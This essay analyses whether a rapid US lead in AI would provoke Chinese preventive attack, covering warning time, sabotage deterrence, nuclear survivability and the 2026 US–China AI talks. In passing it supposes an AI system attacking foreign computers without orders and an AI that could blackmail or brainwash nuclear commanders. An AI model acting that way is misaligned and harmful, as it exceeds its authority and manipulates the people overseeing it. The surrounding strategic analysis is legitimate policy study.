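Spies could fill some of the gaps in what a rival knows. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that an unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Brundage cites a RAND study that found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. If Chinese spies can read the companies' internal messages, they may learn of a jump in capability within days, well before the public does.

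Spies could also steal the breakthrough itself. A finished model is a file, and a state that copied it could catch up with little effort. China might then feel no need to attack, though Delaney adds that China has fewer advanced chips and might not be able to compete even with the same model. Katzke and Futerman think this puts the leading state in a dilemma, because poor security lets its rivals keep pace, while good security may lead them to use force.

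China has also had years of public warning. In 2024, a commission of the US Congress recommended that the United States set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. AI companies publish their test results and the dates by which they hope to automate research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written about using AI to give democracies "robust military superiority". In Benson and Smith's model, very fast alliances are safe only if the target has no warning, and that condition would be hard to meet here.

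A government saves the most time from a warning if it uses the warning to plan. Delaney suggests contingency plans as one policy for people who want states to be able to stop each other's AI projects, because leaders who suddenly decided to act would then have better options. If China already had hidden access to a data centre's power supply and an agreed list of warning signs, it might respond in a few weeks instead of many months.

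Delaney's review of the arguments suggests that very fast progress might take China by surprise, while slow progress would never give the United States a decisive lead. A transition between these extremes, lasting months to years, would probably leave China time to notice and respond. Katzke and Futerman think this middle range is small. They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap, since rivals could otherwise keep up or interfere. If they are right, rivals would have the least time to respond to the shifts they most want to prevent once those shifts had begun, and how much warning they had would matter far more than how long the shift took.

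### Whether a faster route would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection as Brundage that reaching AGI sooner could make war less likely, though for reasons that have little to do with catching a rival unprepared. She thinks the danger is greatest in the years before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares these years with the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the period before AGI. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a move, so fewer misunderstandings would lead to crises.

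Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which governments could see test results, the scale of computing and some of what companies disclose about their models, but not the full designs. She also expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, with less general systems arriving sooner. Her fast route would therefore probably take years, so we can infer little from it about a shift that takes only months.

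Kreps's argument depends on each side seeing what the other is doing, but the claim about response time depends on the declining state not seeing its rival's progress until too late. If China can follow American progress closely, it is less likely to misjudge that progress but has more time to attack. If China can't follow it, an attack may come too late, but the uncertainty that Kreps fears remains. Someone who argues for speed therefore cannot claim both benefits. Keeping only the final stage of development secret may not secure both either, because a rival would notice the sudden silence and could take it as a sign that the final stage had begun.

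A shorter period of uncertainty makes war less likely only if it is also not much more dangerous per year than a longer one. Suppose ten years of slow development carry a 2 per cent risk of war each year, for a total risk of about 18 per cent. If faster development takes only three years at the same yearly risk, the total falls to about 6 per cent. But if moving faster raises the yearly risk to 7 per cent, the total is nearly 20 per cent. In this example, speed helps only if the yearly risk stays below about 6.5 per cent.

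Brundage gives reasons to expect a much higher yearly risk. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, military contacts and strategic thinking, and AI could transform the situation in weeks or months, leaving no time for these. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete evidence, which Brundage calls preemptive war, though it would be preventive.

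Brundage also argues that competition tempts companies to neglect safety and security. The collection's editors suggest that whether he or Kreps is right will depend partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely. Kreps accepts that a state betting on a temporary lead may prefer secrecy, and that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. This is a serious problem for her argument, because a government in a close race has good reason to hide its best results. Her argument is stronger when both sides expect to finish at about the same time, because each then has less to hide.

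### Why an attack might come early

A declining state that expects a very fast shift may attack before the shift begins. Suppose China needs five months to recognise a breakthrough, decide how to respond, and act.

| Length of the shift | Latest moment China can begin its response |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 19 months after the shift starts |
| 12 months | 7 months after |
| 6 months | 1 month after |
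| 3 months | 2 months before |
| 1 month | 4 months before |

If the shift in power takes a year or more, Chinese leaders can wait to see how large the breakthrough is and whether it works. If they expect it to take three months, they have to start responding before there is a breakthrough to observe, relying on forecasts, some of which would be wrong.

How certain leaders need to be that a rival is close to a breakthrough depends on how much they would lose by attacking. With the numbers in the earlier example of hidden weapons programmes, leaders who thought the forecast had a one-in-three chance of being right would reject a war with heavy losses but approve sabotage that risked little, and two times in three they would be sabotaging a project that was not about to succeed. A full war between nuclear powers could destroy so much that no forecast would justify it, so limited attacks are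 more likely.

Rapid change also makes it harder for the leading state to reassure its rival. States keep many promises because they expect to deal with each other again and could be punished for breaking them. A state that had gained complete dominance would no longer have to fear punishment, so its rival would have little reason to trust its earlier promises. As a possible remedy, Delaney mentions that the United States could design its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build new AI systems without this restriction. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to limit itself that much, and China would also need some way to check that the restriction was real.

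Katzke and Futerman base their case against racing on this problem. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that other states know this. If both assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and have reason to attack before the project was complete. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly started a direct military conflict.

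In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, which they think is unlikely to work. Or China might believe it had a good chance of winning the race itself, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no lead it could use to make its systems safe.

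They conclude that both states would do better to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This threshold is low, but the numbers are invented, and a higher reward for racing alone would raise it. A rapid breakthrough could increase that reward, since a state that discovered its rival's secret project late would have little time to catch up.

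### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the peace by threatening early attacks. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tried to get superintelligence alone could expect its rivals to disable the project, so no state would try. Rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then strike it with missiles, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this threat already exists and could delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

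They doubt that any state could protect its data centres. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states let each other observe their data centres, build them far from cities, and agree on what each step of escalation means.

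Timing is a weak point of this proposal. Delaney collects objections from several critics, including that the proposal lacks a clear red line, and gives replies to that one. A threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it, as NATO's readiness to shoot down intruding aircraft deters Russia. And a state that begins with minor sabotage shows its rival where the limits are, which leaves time to negotiate before anything worse happens.

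The reply about gradual escalation works only if AI progress is slow enough. Suppose China plans four steps and allows two months after each for the damage to become clear and the United States to respond, so that the whole sequence takes eight months. If the breakthrough takes only four months, China has time for just two steps and may skip the mild ones. A fast shift could therefore make the first attack more violent, even if it made an attack less likely overall.

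Sabotage can give a rival more time to respond. If a cyberattack delays an American project by six months, China has six more months to gather evidence, negotiate or prepare a stronger response. Like a raid, sabotage also needs less preparation than a war, so the claim that a rival could not respond in time is much weaker for sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that a saboteur can keep an attack secret by passing off the damage as bad luck, because training runs are unpredictable. A company that did not realise it was under attack would have no reason to slow down, and one that wrongly suspected an attack might push its government to retaliate. States in Dong's model had the same difficulty interpreting stalled negotiations.

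Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months, which implies about a 42 per cent chance of such attacks. He gives another 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down, which leaves about 25 per cent for deterrence by sabotage as a whole. These are one researcher's guesses, and he treats the steps as largely independent although he says they influence each other. Still, he doesn't expect lack of time to stop China. He thinks the logic of attacking is strong and is less sure that the Chinese government could bring itself to act.

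### The US–China dialogue of autumn 2026

The United States and China began formal talks on AI in September 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out American limits on chip exports. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

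After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". In a November speech, Bessent said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

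After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese armed forces also have a reason to resist it because, according to an analyst who spoke to VOA, they have been trying to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents.

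So far these talks deal mainly with accidents and misunderstandings. An incident channel could help if a data centre failed and its owners suspected sabotage, or if an AI system attacked foreign computers without orders. Brundage points out that the nuclear powers set up their hotlines only after the Cuban missile crisis, so a channel is useful to have before the first AI crisis. But a government close to a decisive breakthrough would have little reason to report it as an incident.

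Exchanging testing methods could matter more for the timing of a response. If both governments measured models the same way, each could more easily judge how far ahead the other was. This is roughly the transparency that Kreps assumes. It would make a war over a false alarm less likely and make it harder for either side to complete a real breakthrough unnoticed.

The talks have not reduced the motive for preventive action. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the United States tightened its controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead and that the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition. Neither government has publicly offered to limit how large a lead it would build, and a rival's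 lead is what a declining state would have most reason to fear. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of talks would take place on 27 November.

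## Whether dominance through AI would deter or provoke attack

A country that moved too fast for its rivals to respond would still have to get them to do what it wanted, and an overwhelming lead may not be enough for that, contrary to the claim about deterrence. The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, so to dominate any of them, another country would have to be able to attack it, or threaten its vital interests, without losing its own cities in return.

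Most of what people expect from AI would not protect a country from a nuclear-armed rival. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND researcher Karl Mueller lists four powers that advocates of AGI have said it could give its owner: military and cyber force that nobody can withstand, a defence against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating politics abroad. Growth alone would make a country richer and probably better armed, but its rival could still destroy its cities.

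### What a nuclear-armed rival can still do

In the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI, which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, would give its owner neither a reliable disarming strike nor a reliable defence. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but the United States could not invade it without risking a nuclear attack. The example is imperfect because North Korea's artillery protected it even before it had a bomb.

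Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends heavily on how much each side cares about what is at stake. AGI could help its owner defeat a country without nuclear weapons or take territory that matters little to a nuclear rival, but he doubts it could help conquer a nuclear power or force one to give up something vital.

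To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. AI could help find them, but the attack would still depend on a lot of hardware working as intended, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. The defender could add decoys, isolate its command systems from other networks, and send orders in codes printed on paper. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable the weapons only for a while, so the attacker would also have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

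He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Some newer missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys make them harder to stop. A state could also deliver nuclear bombs without missiles, by smuggling small devices into the target country in advance or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

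Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, make a similar case in their interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. They think AI is more promising for finding weapons on land, because the United States probably has more satellite images than its analysts can study. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search for mobile launchers, but the defender could respond cheaply by covering roads with netting or moving the launchers at night.

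Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons. He objects that people cannot discuss policy sensibly if they may assume that an AI has any power physics allows. This is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend on a judgement about which powers are plausible, and nobody has yet built a system that could test that judgement.

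### How many warheads would survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a first strike that is 95 per cent effective. If China had 600 warheads, which is close to public estimates for the mid-2020s, such a strike would leave 30. Some of these might be in storage, but even a few could destroy several American cities.

A missile defence might stop some of the surviving warheads. The next table assumes that China fires every surviving warhead and that the defence is equally likely to stop each one.

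| Share of warheads destroyed | Warheads left | Chance that at least one gets past a defence that stops 90% | Chance that at least one gets past a defence that stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 95% | 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 99% | 6 | 47% | 6% |

An excellent strike and an excellent defence would work much better together than either would alone. Combining them is a better argument for dominance than a perfect version of either. But even with the extremely good defence in the last column, American leaders would be accepting a 6 per cent chance of losing at least one city, based on figures that nobody had tested in war.

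The table also treats each warhead's fate as independent, but real failures come in groups. If China had three submarines at sea and the United States had a 95 per cent chance of finding each, there would be a 14 per cent chance that at least one escaped. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, though Chinese submarines may carry far fewer. A decoy that fooled the defence once could also fool it every time.

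A full nuclear exchange would probably destroy at least half of what the two states are fighting over, which is enough in Powell's model to rule out a preventive war by a patient state. If AI cannot remove the danger of retaliation, the leading state cannot dominate its rival, and the rival has much less reason to attack to prevent domination. Peace would then depend on the existing nuclear stalemate and very little on the speed of the AI transition.

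### A period of vulnerability

Most of these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes before those states adapt, their nuclear forces can be vulnerable for a time.

Suppose an American breakthrough makes China's mobile launchers easy to find. The United States needs three months to deploy it, and China needs twelve months to build tunnels and decoys. If China notices at the start, its launchers are vulnerable for nine months. If it notices only when the system is working, they are vulnerable for a full year. If the United States had needed two years and China had noticed after six months, the countermeasures would have been ready six months before the American system.

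A breakthrough in software is the most likely kind to leave China's leaders unaware, for a while, that they had lost a reliable means of retaliation. A network of sensors across the ocean would take years to build, and China would probably see it coming. But the United States could use better software to search images it already had, and Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not detect this. A cyberattack could then delay China's order to fire long enough for American forces to destroy the remaining launchers.

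Some countermeasures are quick but can be dangerous. A government that feared losing contact with its forces could authorize commanders in advance to retaliate. British submarines carry a letter with the prime minister's instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that could launch a retaliatory strike even if its leaders were dead. A state that hurriedly adopted such measures would be harder to disarm, but a false alarm or a mistake would be more likely to start a war.

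American leaders would also have to decide to use the advantage before it disappeared. As Lalwani points out, a president might not trust an AI system to locate all of China's weapons. Armed forces would need time to build the breakthrough into their plans, and the United States did not attack when it had an atomic monopoly. A deliberate first strike is therefore unlikely even during a period of vulnerability.

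Fearon also thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A state whose weapons might not survive an attack has a reason to use them early, and its rival knows this. He also considers it plausible that a faster arrival of AGI would be more destabilising, because panicked responses would be likelier. The argument that fast shifts are safer is therefore especially weak in the case of AI. A fast transition might be over before China could stop it, but it would also give China less time to protect its nuclear forces.

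### Acting on a false belief

If Fearon is right, AGI will not make any country dominant over a nuclear rival, but leaders might still go to war because they believe it will. Mueller argues that whether leaders attack depends more on what they believe the technology can do than on what it can actually do. He cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as an example of what desperation can lead to, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel much the same desperation if they expected to lose the AI race decisively.

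If Chinese leaders knew that AGI would leave their nuclear deterrent intact, they would have little reason to attack an American AI project. But if they believed American executives who promised overwhelming military power, they would have as much reason to attack as if the promise were true. Conversely, leaders who wrongly dismiss a real danger do nothing about it, which can keep the peace for a time.

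*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that states have an incentive to attack preventively if they merely believe that AGI brings a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could reduce the risk of preventive war. A government would probably not attack a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But governments have risked nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and they would be more likely to do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Disbelief might therefore prevent war for years and then disappear within weeks, when leaders would have the least time to think.

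For a war to start, leaders also have to decide that force would help them. Mueller thinks deterrence should usually work against large attacks, because their consequences are obvious. He is less confident about small or secret ones, which a state may see as low-risk and its rival may be unable to trace. He also notes that China might not want to stop American progress. It could let the United States make the discoveries, steal or copy them, and try to put them to better use.

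He recommends, among other things, that the leading state avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He doubts that the American government could do much to prevent such exaggeration, since AI companies have a strong interest in raising expectations to attract investment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that teaching political leaders how powerful AI might become could make some of them more willing to attack, but he notes that most people would think it crazy not to tell them.

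### What would make an attack more likely

Clark was discussing work by two researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assess the danger of a preventive war over AGI using a small set of variables, which Clark quotes from the later RAND version:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
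- how much those actions would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including extreme demands that it might make once it is stronger

These variables largely match Levy's account of the preventive motive. How well an attack would work matters because an attack that delays a rival by only a few weeks may be worth very little. In Powell's model, later conflict is a given because the rising state always uses its new strength to demand more. If Chinese leaders believed the United States would leave them alone after getting AGI, they would have much less reason to attack, however large the shift in power.

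Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the absolute probability of war is low. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, states the second finding in terms of preventive attacks rather than preventive war. Preventive attacks include acts short of war, such as sabotaging a data centre, which may be more likely than war.

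According to the passage Clark quotes from the later version, leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders may think they have time to catch up.

This finding counts against the idea that a fast shift would be safer because its result would be overwhelming, but it does not show that the state could attack in time. It also comes from reasoning about scenarios, because there is no record of states competing for AGI.

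### Attacking to keep a lead

An overwhelming lead might deter other states from attacking the leader, but it might not stop the leader from attacking them. Like the first Maori tribes to get muskets, the leader might attack because it expected its rivals to catch up.

Powell's condition does not explain why an attack to keep a monopoly should be more likely than one to prevent it. Suppose AGI would raise its owner's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.95. A rival that attacked beforehand would be trying to avoid a shift of 0.45. An owner that attacked afterwards would be trying to avoid a shift of the same size if it expected the rival to catch up and return its chance of winning to 0.5. In both cases, a patient state would attack if war destroyed less than about 31 per cent of the prize.

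The difference could come from how much each side knows. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to forecast how powerful AGI will be. If it sees only an even chance that AGI will be so powerful, it will attack only if war would destroy less than about 18 per cent of the prize. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, and may be able to use it to reduce its losses in an attack. But it still has to guess how soon its rival will catch up.

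AI may be especially likely to create this motive, because spies could steal a finished model and let a rival catch up quickly. One fast shift could then lead straight to another in the opposite direction, so the claim about completed change would not apply. Leaders may also attack simply because they can. RAND's summary of an article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues includes the possibility that AI could convince leaders they had new opportunities for aggression, though the article's title says that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

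Some American analysts have begun to discuss what the United States should do if China gets ahead in AI. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

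The possible measures range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China has completed AGI. At an online event the following week, Stokes said the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such extreme action. He accepts that strikes could lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea of attacking data centres over how China might use them "the height of recklessness".

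Stokes recommends an exercise and preparation, not an attack. Strikes before China had AGI would be an attempt to prevent a Chinese monopoly, so they do not illustrate the case that Burdette and Demelash found more likely. But the United States is currently ahead, and losing that lead to an unexpected Chinese breakthrough would feel much the same to leaders in Washington.

Stokes also argues in the CNAS report that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, which weakens the case for striking. Its owner would have to find uses that worked and were worth the cost. If this took years, the other country could respond less violently after the breakthrough, so a government would need strong evidence of an immediate danger to justify starting a war. He also notes that nobody may be able to tell when AGI arrives, which would make that evidence hard to get.

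In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This shows that a state at war may be willing to attack a large American company's computers in another country. It is much weaker evidence that China or the United States would start a war over AI, because Iran was already under attack, so it did not have to fear starting a war, and it was hitting many kinds of targets in the region.

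### When attacking becomes easier

AI could also make attacks easier for everyone, without giving either side a lead. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe) finds that this does not always leave states worse off. In its model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because each can deter the other with few weapons. As attacking gets easier, they have to spend more to keep the peace.

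States are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage, because they then need large armies to deter attacks, and the wars that still occur are long and destructive. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be quick and decisive. With its rival gone, the winner also saves the cost of arming against it.

In the simplest version of the model, the expense of staying armed can lead a state to attack. Suppose each state has resources worth 1 per period, and they divide a dispute worth 0.4 evenly. A winner would gain the whole dispute and the loser's resources, which it values at 0.8 per period, but would bear war costs of 0.2 per period. Each state values a period at 0.9 of the one before. If arms take a tenth of its resources, a state gains from attacking only if its chance of winning is above about 0.55. If they take three tenths, the threshold falls to about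 0.46, and a state with an even chance would rather fight than keep arming.

This result concerns the states' welfare, not the likelihood of war. In the model, moving from extreme defensive to extreme offensive advantage takes the states from certain peace to certain war. In Benson and Smith's result about alliances, by contrast, the risk of war peaks at middling speed. The model's two states are identical, so it cannot show how a state would respond if only its rival had powerful AI. It also does not cover how quickly a lead appears.

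Bressler and colleagues warn that leaders have often expected a quick victory in wars that turned out to be long. Their examples include Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. A war between nuclear powers could be very short and still be far more destructive than any long war in the past, so the benefit of a quick war may not apply.

### Promises and protection

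In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, another researcher at RAND, proposes a plan to reduce the temptation to attack. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. The most important part of the plan is resilience, which means preparing society and the AI industry to withstand attacks and accidents.

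He offers this as an alternative to the sabotage proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He also thinks their comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. During the Cold War, each side was safer because the other could not gain by striking first, whereas their proposal depends on a constant threat to strike first. His point about hundreds of sites is convincing for missile strikes but less so for secret sabotage, which could set back an important training run without hitting that many targets.

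Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would need testing and factories would need time to make new products, so no country would gain complete control in a single moment. He accepts that leaders who expected a sudden change might still attack, but he thinks they would see that progress was gradual. If he is wrong about this, his plan would be under the most strain when the countries needed it most, because a promise not to attack would be hard to believe if one side thought it was about to lose its independence.

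In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rely less on promises. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's rapidly changing AI weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. If the transition is fast, their strategy has an advantage over Mazarr's because a country can protect itself without trusting its rival. But it would have to begin years in advance, because dispersing and strengthening large data centres would take more than a few months.

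Protection must also be paid for early. Mueller notes that private companies may resist spending money on it, and that an enemy can attack whatever remains unprotected. Protection can also conflict with reassurance. If the United States made its data centres very hard to attack, China would have fewer ways to stop a project it feared, and might have a reason to act before the work was finished, because the protection would itself be a shift in power.

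Making nuclear forces harder to destroy causes less conflict. If Chinese leaders were confident that enough of their weapons would survive any attack, an American lead in AI would threaten them less, and they would have less reason to strike American data centres. American leaders would also have less reason to fear a Chinese lead if they were confident in their own forces. Each government would have to accept that it could not disarm the other. Mueller suggests that the United States accepted this kind of vulnerability without much enthusiasm, mainly because missile defence was so difficult.
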